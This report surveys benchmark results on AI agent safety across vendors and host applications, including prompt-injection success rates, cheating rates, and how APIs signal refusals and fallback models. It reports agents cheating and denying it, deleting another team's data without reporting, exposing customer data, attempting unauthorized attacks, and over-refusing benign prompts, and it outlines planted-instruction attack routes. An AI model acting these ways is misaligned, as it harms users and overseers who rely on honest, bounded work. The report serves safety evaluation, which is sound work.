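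Capability alone doesn't show whether models behave alike when given the same tools, however. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent program, the 16 servers, the 75 tools and the attacks the same, and changed only the model. It ran each of nine models through 375 trials covering 25 types of attack. The table shows the overall attack success rate and the rates for two of the four places where attacks could enter. "Servers and tools" covers tool descriptions and results. "Client" covers the host's connector, which reads messages and assembles them for the model.

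| Model | All attacks | Servers and tools | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.3% | 44.2% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 47.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.1% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.5% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.5% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.0% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.1% | 69.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.6% | 73.9% | 98.1% |

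Overall, attacks succeeded less often against Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, small models that ran on an ordinary workstation, than against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. This is consistent with MSB. But attacks succeeded least often against the two Claude models, which are far more capable than either small model. On attacks through servers and tools, the small models had no clear advantage over the larger ones. Skill with tools may make a model easier to exploit by default, but a vendor can evidently train away much of that weakness.

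The ranking needs some caution because Anthropic's models did best, and an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the outcome for 15 of the 25 attack types. Fixed checks of the execution record decided the other ten. When Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks both ways, the two methods gave different success rates.

The absolute rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Claude models resisted nearly every attack in Trajectory Labs' browser test, even with permission checks off, but 44.3% of attacks in COPEX succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. Some COPEX attacks happen where no model could detect them. One redirects the connection between the agent and a server, and it succeeded against all nine models. This raises every model's average attack success rate but isn't evidence about the vendors' training.

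### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent can also misbehave when neither the user nor the server intends harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and covers the newest models. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Cheating here means satisfying the scoring system or the letter of the goal without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using and didn't file a report. The task required some deletion, so labeling the deletion tool as destructive would not have prevented this unless the host had also stopped the call.

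Across 25 scenarios, the average share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates among the 20 models, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%. The order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, though uncertainty of this size can't explain a gap of 50 points.

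Headlines about cheating can make the models sound much more alike than they are, because nearly all of them cheat at some point but they differ in how often. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit to cheating when asked.

Models also respond differently to the same instruction not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. As with DeepSeek's response to the encouragement to use tools, an instruction that works on most vendors' models can have the opposite effect on a few.

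A vendor that does well on one measure of safety may do less well on another, so "safety behavior" is not a single quality. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, while OpenAI and Anthropic did best on cheating. Gemini 3.1 was among the weakest models in COPEX a few months earlier. Google may have improved its models in between, or the two tests may use different kinds of attacks.

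### Differences between models of one vendor

Two models from the same vendor can behave less alike than models from different vendors. The table compares pairs of models from one vendor on three of the tests.

| Vendor and measure | One model | Another model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, refusal of plainly harmful biology prompts | GPT-5.5: 100% | GPT-5.4 Mini: 10.7% | 89.3 |
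| Google, refusal of plainly harmful biology prompts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 96.0% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 45.3% | 50.7 |
| Anthropic, refusal of benign biology prompts | Claude Opus 4.7: 76.6% | Claude Opus 4.6: 33.3% | 43.3 |
| Google, cheating | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | 54.8 |
| Anthropic, cheating | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% | 10.0 |
| Anthropic, attacks in COPEX | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 45.1% | Claude Opus 4.7: 44.3% | 0.8 |
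| OpenAI, attacks in COPEX | GPT-5 Mini: 68.0% | GPT-5.5: 67.5% | 0.5 |

Some of the widest gaps are between a leading model and a smaller, cheaper one from the same vendor. On the plainly harmful biology prompts, the small models from OpenAI and Google refused far less often than the large ones. Vendors may put less safety training into their small models, or those models may be worse at recognizing a harmful aim. Size may also contribute to the gap in cheating between the two Google models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is both smaller and from an earlier generation, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

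Updates can change behavior just as sharply. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same prompts. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt the earlier versions had refused, plus 23 more, 21 of which were benign. Dual-use refusals were already at 100%, so the update made the model less helpful to researchers without increasing refusals in that category.

OpenAI's models are a counterexample. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI turned off the filters meant to block such activity, so the rates describe what the model attempts without them, whereas customers would normally use the model with the filters on. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, though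 the two tests measure different things.

A vendor's name sometimes still helps predict how a model will behave. All four Claude models in RefusalBench refused every dual-use prompt, and the two in COPEX had nearly the same attack success rate. Such similarities would arise if a vendor used one filter across a product line or trained all its models with the same method. Where a vendor does neither, its name is a poor predictor. Gemini 4 Neon cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5 but not more than Claude Opus 5, so whether Google's agents cheat more than Anthropic's depends on which models are compared.

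When a host lets users change models, switching between models from the same vendor can change behavior more than switching vendors. On Gray Swan's cheating measure, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by 3.3 points, while moving from Google's Gemini 4 Neon to its Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the rate by almost 55 points. A company that approves "Google models" for use with its document store therefore approves both Gemini models, despite the large difference in their cheating rates.

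### What a common tool interface equalizes

MCP gives every model access to the same actions, and it also lets attackers write one malicious server and try it against each vendor's agents. An attack that bypasses the model, such as the redirected connection in COPEX, may work equally well whichever vendor trained the model.

The interface doesn't determine whether a model makes the call, refuses to make it, or makes it and then refuses in words. A server developer who tests a deletion tool only with a cautious model could easily conclude that the tool doesn't need its own confirmation step. But another model might send an identical `tools/call` message on a vague request and delete the same document.

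Most of the exact rates are out of date. Newer releases have replaced the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, and the Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 models in RefusalBench and COPEX. MSB and MCP-SafetyBench are older still, from 2025. Among these comparisons, only Gray Swan's includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and it still finds large differences between vendors.

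COPEX can't show whether the differences between vendors' models are growing or shrinking, because no earlier test measured the same thing. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about 7 points of one another on cheating, which could mean that the three companies are converging or that they were never far apart on this measure. Because COPEX's servers, tools and attacks are fixed and public, researchers could run it again on the current models and compare the new spread with the 37 points that separated Claude Opus 4.7 from Grok 4.3.

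## How much of an agent's safety comes from the model and how much from the host application?

To learn how much the host matters, researchers have to vary both the host and the model, ideally by running every model in every host.

Suppose a company runs models from five vendors in a single host. The five agents should refuse requests and be compromised by attacks at similar rates if safety depends mainly on the host, but those rates will still differ if it depends mainly on the model. A host may also make one vendor's model safer and another's less safe, so moving to one host could change which vendor looks safest without making the vendors more alike.

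### Four models in three hosts

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models in three open-source hosts. In each of 128 cases, the user asks for something harmless and the agent finds a planted instruction in a file, message, web page or extension. The cases cover six kinds of work, from setting up the host to cleaning up after a security incident. The agents worked in sealed environments with simulated payment and messaging services, and each model-host combination ran every case three times. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack succeeded, and its verdicts matched those from fixed rules in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. The table gives the attack success rates, with averages added.

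| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

Kimi was the most vulnerable model in every host, which suggests that the model affects safety. But attacks on GLM succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, and GLM was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but only the third safest in OpenClaw. In one case, GLM gave away newly issued credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the hosts differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorized, though they don't treat single runs as proof.

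### Splitting the variation

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, can divide the differences in this table into parts attributable to the model, the host and the pairing of the two. The split below is this report's own calculation from the twelve figures, not a result that Bai and colleagues published.

The calculation starts from the overall average of 43.5%. Kimi's average is 23.7 points above this, DeepSeek's is 8.7 above, GLM's is 13.2 below and MiniMax's is 19.3 below. Squaring these four differences, adding them up and multiplying by three, because each model ran in three hosts, gives about 3,546. The same steps for the three hosts, multiplying by four because each host ran four models, give about 995. The total is the sum of the squared differences between each of the twelve figures and the overall average, which is about 5,375.

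The remaining 830 or so comes from specific pairings of model and host application. For example, GLM's average is 13.2 points below the overall average and OpenClaw's is 11.7 above, so the expected rate for GLM in OpenClaw is 42.0%. The actual rate was 54.7%, which is 12.7 points worse.

The model accounts for about 66% of the variation in attack success rate, the host for 19%, and the specific pairing of model and host for 15%. Switching between two models in the same host changes the rate by 27 percentage points on average, and switching between two hosts with the same model changes it by 19. The four models would still differ if they all ran in one host, since the gap between the most and least vulnerable is 43 points in Nanobot and about 50 in each of the other two hosts.

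The shares are based on only twelve figures, so they depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. The model's share falls to 46% without Kimi and rises to 76% without GLM. All four models are open-weight, because Bai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only in OpenClaw. The cases also cover only planted instructions, so the split might be different for harmful requests from users. Chance differences between the three runs matter less, because they account for very little of the pairing share.

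The host's share also depends on whether it includes the pairing. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies the same kind of split to medical agents, includes it. On that definition, the host accounts for 34% of the variation in HarnessRisk.

Nanobot's attack rates may be low partly because agents did less in it. DeepSeek completed 80.0% of the users' tasks in Nanobot, compared with 94.5% in OpenClaw and 97.6% in Hermes. Bai and colleagues also counted the runs in which the agent finished the task and the attack left no trace. These made up 36% of runs in OpenClaw, 51% in Nanobot and 53% in Hermes, so by this measure Hermes is at least as safe as Nanobot.

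### Eleven models on coding tasks

V3AST-Bench, the coding benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in October 2026, is a larger test of this reading. They ran 51 of the 55 possible combinations of 11 models and five hosts: Codex, Claude Code, the coding agents OpenCode and Pi, and the deliberately minimal Mini-SWE-agent.

To keep weak agents from passing as safe, the benchmark pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless version that requires the same work. In one risky task, a failing check should stop the agent from merging a code change, and in the harmless version the check passes. Each agent attempts both versions four times. A risky task counts toward the safety score only if the agent completed the harmless version every time, and the agent fails the task if any of its four risky runs causes harm. Programs test for the harm directly, for example by checking whether a fake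 password reached an outside server.

The table gives the share of counted tasks in which the agent did harm at least once.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 88.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.4% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.8% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 46.9% | 44.7% |
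| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 70.4% | not run | 66.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | not run | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |

In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 24.3% of the counted risky tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol did harm on 63.6%. Both models completed 97.2% of the harmless tasks in all four attempts, so competence doesn't explain the gap. The host was also the same, so the gap probably comes from how Alibaba and OpenAI trained their models.

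The same split as before, again an original calculation, gives the model an even larger share here. Across the three hosts that ran all 11 models, about 97% of the variation is associated with the model, 0.3% with the host and 3% with the specific pairing of the two. Including Codex and Claude Code limits the comparison to the seven models that ran in all five hosts, and the shares become 92%, 1% and 6%. The model's share is still about 90% when only the newest leading model from each of the five vendors is included, so the large share is not just due to the weak Qwen models widening the range.

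Feng and colleagues also report that the safety of stronger models depends more on the host. In a task-by-task comparison, the two weakest models did harm on most tasks in every host, while switching hosts more often changed the outcome for the other models. The overall rates fit this pattern only loosely. GLM-5.3 went from 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent to 77.0% in Codex, and Qwen3.8-Max from 18.7% in Pi to 33.3% in Claude Code. But GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 varied by only 6 or 7 points, less than the weak Qwen3.5-27B. Part of the pattern may also arise because a model that fails nearly every task has little room to vary.

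The host's share is tiny partly because of how the test was set up. Feng and colleagues turned off permission checks in Claude Code, and both approvals and the sandbox in Codex, so that the agents could run unattended. The test therefore didn't measure the effect of approval defaults, which differ greatly between hosts. A host that required approval for every destructive call could reduce very different models' rates of harm to similar levels, provided that people read the approval prompts.

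### A vendor's model in its own host and elsewhere

Although vendors develop their models and hosts together, the models tested did not always behave best in their own vendor's host. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's newest model in the test, did harm least often in Claude Code, but the older Opus 4.6 did slightly better in OpenCode. Both OpenAI models did harm more often in Codex than in any of the three other hosts, by 2 to 7 points.

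Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast on different tasks. Their benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. In each task, several agents work together, and each agent may use only certain tools and records. The table gives their safety score, which averages how well the agents kept to the limits on tools, records and information sharing. Higher scores mean safer behavior.

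| Model | In OpenClaw | In the vendor's own host |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 (Claude Code) |

GPT-5.4 was safer than both Claude models in OpenClaw but less safe than both in the vendors' own hosts. The gap between the best and worst safety scores was 0.19 in both settings, so the shared host reversed the order of the vendors without making their scores more alike. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's lower score in Codex to the larger number of actions it took there, which also helped it complete more of each task.

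None of these researchers ran a GPT model in Claude Code or a Claude model in Codex. Feng and colleagues left out those pairings because each host drops the other vendor's reasoning records when it sends the conversation back to the model. The model would have lost its reasoning at every step, so a poor result might have reflected that loss.

Models from other vendors can run in both Codex and Claude Code. Feng and colleagues tested seven of them in both hosts. Five did harm more often in Codex, and two did harm more often in Claude Code. The average harm rate was 6 points higher in Codex, but only about 1.5 points higher without GLM-5.3.

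*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) also compares the two hosts. The researchers collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Some of the skills were malicious, and others were dangerous only if the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. The researchers paired each skill with an ordinary task and tested 13 models in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 17.1% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI.

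We can't tell how much of that range is due to the model and how much to the host, because most of the models ran only in their own vendor's application. The comparison of seven products in *HarnessSafe* (2026) has the same problem. Attacks succeeded in 1.27% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and in 10.81% against Kimi K3 in Hermes, but the difference could come from either the model or the host.

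*OpenSkillRisk* tested two models in both Codex and Claude Code. DeepSeek V3.2 behaved unsafely in 33.5% of tasks in Codex and 30.0% in Claude Code, while GLM 5.1 did so in 18.6% and 20.9%, respectively. These differences, nine and six tasks out of 263, could easily be chance. But in Feng and colleagues' tests, results for GLM-5.3, a later version, differed by 34 points between the same two hosts. A model that behaves similarly in two hosts may therefore behave differently in them on other tasks or after an update.

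### What in a host changes the outcome

Feng and colleagues trace some of the harm in Codex to its standing instructions, which tell the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the user's request. In one task, the user asked Kimi-K3 to let people download internal support files without logging in. The model recognized that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that it couldn't ask because approvals were off and it had orders to work autonomously, and it published the change. In another run, Kimi-K3 interpreted the same instruction as being about finishing tasks, not overriding safety judgment, and stopped. Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. The test's settings also contributed, because the model could have asked the user if approvals had been on.

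In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) changed the parts of a host one at a time. The study tested four open-weight models in five simple hosts, with 156 cases per combination (3,120 runs), using a simulated bank with rules based on European Union law. One host gave the model the whole rulebook, another made it search for the relevant rule, and a third had a second copy of the model review each action and message. Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across the five hosts. One Qwen model handled 82.1% of cases correctly with the searchable rulebook and 93.6% with the reviewer, while one DeepSeek model stayed within 2 points across all five hosts.

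The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without causing more refusals of permitted requests. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst model, from 7.7 points in the same host without a reviewer to 3.9 points with one. A shared host would need this kind of effect to make vendors' agents more alike, though the gap is small enough that it could have shrunk by chance. The reviewer couldn't correct every weakness. The models often miscounted the days in a 14-day withdrawal period, and the reviewer, which was the same model as the agent it checked, apparently miscounted them too.

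In the bank study, the model accounts for 25% of the variation, the host for 33% and the pairing for 42%. Much of this is probably noise, since each figure comes from 156 cases and could be off by about 5 points. The model's share also depends on which models are studied. These four were about equally reliable to begin with, so they contributed little variation. The model would look more important in a study that included both very safe and very unsafe models.

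A host's instructions and checks may affect an agent's safety more than the way the host connects to its tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that the choice among seven hosts affected cost more, and more consistently, than the choice between MCP and the command line. They did not measure safety.

### Refusals and answers without risky tools

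A host can also change whether a model refuses a plainly harmful request. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside five agents built for scientific work. They sent each request three times and counted it as a failure if the model gave harmful help at least once.

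GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests when asked directly. Its failure rate rose to 20%, 24% and 72% inside three of the five agents and barely changed inside the other two. A developer who tested only the model would have missed most of these failures.

The effect was much smaller in newer models. The agent that raised GPT-5.2's rate by 70 points raised GPT-5.5's by 46 and GPT-5.6-Luna's by 18, and it had no effect on GPT-6-Luna. None of the five agents increased GPT-6-Luna's failures on direct requests. This contrasts with Feng and colleagues' finding that stronger models depend more on the host. Both results may be right, because a plainly harmful request gives the model a clear reason to refuse in any host, whereas many of the coding tasks hide the danger in ordinary work. All four models came from OpenAI, so the chemistry results can't show whether a host affects different vendors' models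 equally.

On question-answering tests, the host seems to matter little on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three simple hosts. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analyzed 60,112 of them. The choice of host explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

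Two of the three hosts changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, which divides a question into smaller ones and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop was a side effect of dividing the questions, which usually left out the multiple-choice options. The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, the third host lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

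The 0.5% can't be compared directly with the host's 19% in HarnessRisk because the two figures use different scales. Gringras split the variation among individual answers, which differ for many reasons unrelated to the host. The HarnessRisk split uses averages over 384 runs, where most of those other differences cancel out. On Gringras's scale, the hosts in HarnessRisk would explain about 3% of the variation and the models about 12%. The host's influence is still larger in HarnessRisk than in Gringras's study, perhaps because the HarnessRisk agents had tools and faced attackers.

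### One set of scenarios, two test setups

Results can also depend on who builds the test. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes a late-2024 exercise in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same math test and got different results. The institutes traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted the answers and how long they allowed the answers to be.

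An agent test has many more parts that can differ. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes agreed on 12 everyday tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's first day or processing a refund, in which an agent could leak private data without any attacker. They used the same three models, scoring criteria and judge, and ran every task ten times with each model. Both connected the agents to tools through MCP servers, but each institute built its own host and tool environment.

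For each model, the table shows the share of runs that broke no safety criterion and the share that were also entirely correct.

| Tasks and model | Safe, Singapore's setup | Safe, Korea's setup | Correct and safe, Singapore's setup | Correct and safe, Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, Model A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's tasks, Model B | 100% | 98.3% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
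| Singapore's tasks, Model C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model A | 46.4% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's tasks, Model B | 60.0% | 52.9% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's tasks, Model C | 36.5% | 38.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Results from the two setups differ most for Model B on Singapore's tasks. It was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's setup and in 21 of 60 in Korea's. Almost all of the gap comes from correctness, since Model B was safe in nearly every run in both setups.

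Safety results in the two setups differ by at most 8 points, which could be chance with about 60 runs, and Model B was the safest of the three models in both. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the institutes didn't score exactly the same events. On Singapore's tasks, Model A failed to reach the step where a leak could occur for 12.8% of the safety criteria in Korea's setup and 2.1% in Singapore's. Baek and colleagues excluded those criteria, as well as 17 of Singapore's runs that hit a length limit.

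## What happens to a refusal or safety warning when it passes into another vendor's software?

A host has to detect a refusal to respond to it sensibly. When a company runs several vendors' models in one host, refusals arrive in different formats, as do warnings that an action needs the user's approval. Either the host or a translation layer has to interpret them.

### How three APIs report a refusal

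A vendor's API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the vendor's models, returns each answer with a code for why the model stopped. An answer can be missing or incomplete because the model declined, a separate filter intervened, or the text reached a length limit. Ideally, the host software would show the user the model's explanation if the model declined, try something else if a filter intervened, and request the rest of the answer if it reached the length limit.

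| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declined | Text in a `refusal` field, finish reason `stop` | Ordinary text, though Anthropic's guides conflict | Ordinary text, finish reason `STOP` (image models) |
| A filter intervened | Finish reason `content_filter` | Stop reason `refusal`, with a category | A block reason for the prompt, or a safety code for the answer |
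| The answer was too long | `length` | `max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | `MAX_TOKENS` |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "refusal", but for different events. OpenAI uses the `refusal` field when a model declines, and reserves `content_filter` for content that its filters have removed. OpenAI's sample code for answers in a fixed data format checks that the finish reason is `stop`, then checks the `refusal` field separately. A program that reads only the finish reason could therefore mistake a refusal for a normal answer.

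Anthropic's `refusal` code usually means that a safety classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, has intervened. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that input that fails a validation check produces an error instead, and that a model that declines by itself answers in ordinary text. But in a guide for the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said the model's own refusals also arrive with the `refusal` code. A developer who relies on either account could misread some refusals.

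The refusal signal also varies between Anthropic's products. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, which normally marks a completed answer. Anthropic tells developers to check a second field, but that field can be empty on a refused turn.

Google gives more detail about its filters. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response has a block reason and no answer. If a filter blocks the answer, Google Cloud returns an entry with a finish reason but no content. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Enums.FinishReason*, part of an independent client library, lists separate codes for safety, blocklisted terms, prohibited content, sensitive personal information and copyright. But when an image model itself declines, Google Cloud usually returns a text explanation with `STOP`, the code for a normal ending.

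The vendors' instructions to the caller also differ in detail. OpenAI's sample raises an error and leaves the next step to the developer. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to read the details of the refusal and retry on another Claude model. It also tells them to discard any partial answer, and to remove or rephrase the refused turn if they stay with the same model. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* attributes `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, one of Google's reasons for blocking a prompt, to a filter that developers can't configure, so changing the safety settings won't unblock the prompt.

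### One declined request, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to check its document store for security flaws, and the cybersecurity classifier on Claude Fable 5 declines the request. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can decline legitimate work. The agent runs in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for testing models from many vendors through one format.

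Anthropic's API returns the refusal as a successful HTTP response, so a monitoring system that counts only errors would miss it. The response has no content, but it includes the stop reason `refusal`, the category `cyber` and a readable explanation. Inspect then changes the stop reason to `content_filter`, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains, and keeps the category and explanation in a separate field.

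The new name is arguably more accurate, because a filter did intervene. But an agent that reads only the stop reason loses the refusal's category, so it can't treat a `cyber` refusal differently from a `reasoning_extraction` refusal, which Anthropic uses when a prompt asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends using another model for most refused requests, but changing the prompt for `reasoning_extraction` refusals.

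What the agent does next depends on its settings in Inspect.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Default for Inspect's basic agent | The agent stops, and Inspect scores whatever it has done |
| `retry_refusals` | The agent sends the request again, up to a set number of times |
| `fallback_models` | Another Claude model tries to answer within the same request |
| `fail_on_refusal` | The run fails with an error that includes the model and the category |

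Under the default, the run typically scores zero, and UK AISI notes that this result looks the same as a real failure at the task. A test comparing vendors could therefore record a cautious filter as a lack of skill. Another type of agent in Inspect retries three times by default, but Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

The `fail_on_refusal` setting makes the problem visible, though not always. If another company's agent program runs inside Inspect and catches every kind of error from its API calls, it can suppress the error that this setting raises. UK AISI's solution is to run such programs in a sandbox, where the test fails regardless of how the program handles the error.

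Ordinary agent loops can also hide a refusal. One of Anthropic's guides includes a short example that runs tools while the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns anything else as the final response. A refusal would end that loop just as a finished task would. The guide recommends handling `refusal` separately, but a developer who copied only the short example would have to add that check.

### Formats that several vendors share

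MCP has no message for a refusal, but a server can detect one in an unusual case called sampling, in which the server sends the host a request to run the model for it. If the model refuses and `fail_on_refusal` is on, UK AISI's Inspect returns an MCP error to the server. Inspect also returns an MCP error when the request exceeds a limit, so an error alone does not show that the model refused.

OpenAI's API format has a `refusal` field, which other companies have adopted. Cloudflare, which offers models from many vendors, requires the field in its output format for a GLM model and allows the same five finish reasons as OpenAI. Its published schema for a Grok model makes the field optional and accepts any text as the finish reason. OpenRouter's *OpenAIResponsesRefusalContent* describes a separate content type for refusals, taken from OpenAI's newer Responses format.

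These formats reserve a field for a refusal, but they can't make another vendor's model use it. If Claude or Gemini declines in ordinary text, a gateway (a service that passes requests to many vendors' models) would have to interpret the text before it could fill in the field. A thread on Google's developer forum, *OpenAI Compatibility API does not support message.refusal field set to null*, reports that even an empty field can cause trouble in the version of Google's API that imitates OpenAI's.

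Merging codes can also make an ordinary error look like a refusal. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for developers, has the finish reason `content-filter`. According to AI SDK's *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a developer can get this code after describing the desired data format in a way that OpenAI doesn't support. An agent that switched models whenever it received `content-filter` would then treat a programming mistake as a safety decision.

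A common format can keep these events separate. Strands Agents, a toolkit that works with several vendors' models, has different stop reasons for a classifier's refusal, content removed by safety mechanisms, and a block by a guardrail policy. It uses "refusal" in Anthropic's sense, whereas Cloudflare's GLM format uses it in OpenAI's, so a developer who moves between them has to check which meaning applies.

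Approval requests can also depend on the vendor's API, even when the tool uses MCP. OpenAI's Responses API can call a remote MCP server directly. If the call needs approval, OpenAI sends the application an `mcp_approval_request`, which the application has to handle before the tool runs. Despite its name, this item is part of OpenAI's format, so a developer can't assume that another vendor's API will send it.

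### When a weaker model answers instead

In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who often met refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 switch to Sonnet 4. With Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the API could itself switch models after a refusal, within a single request. The developer had to name the replacement, and that month's version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* used Claude Opus 4.8 as its example.

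Developers can now name up to three replacement models or let Anthropic choose one based on the category of the refusal. Some categories have no recommended replacement, in which case the refusal stands. The feature is optional, and only a classifier's decision triggers it, not a rate limit or server error on the original model.

The replacement model may be less capable. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards to match its abilities, so a request that is too risky for a powerful model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Switching models probably helps many legitimate users, who get an answer instead of a refusal. But if a company tested only Fable 5, a model it never tested may do some of its work, and models from the same vendor can differ widely in how safely they use tools. Naming a replacement in advance lets the company test that model too.

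When one model declines a request and another takes over, the API sends details of the switch to the calling software. The `model` field names the model that answered, and a marker in the content records which model declined, which one took over and the category of the refusal. A usage record lists every attempt. The person using the application sees this information only if the host displays it.

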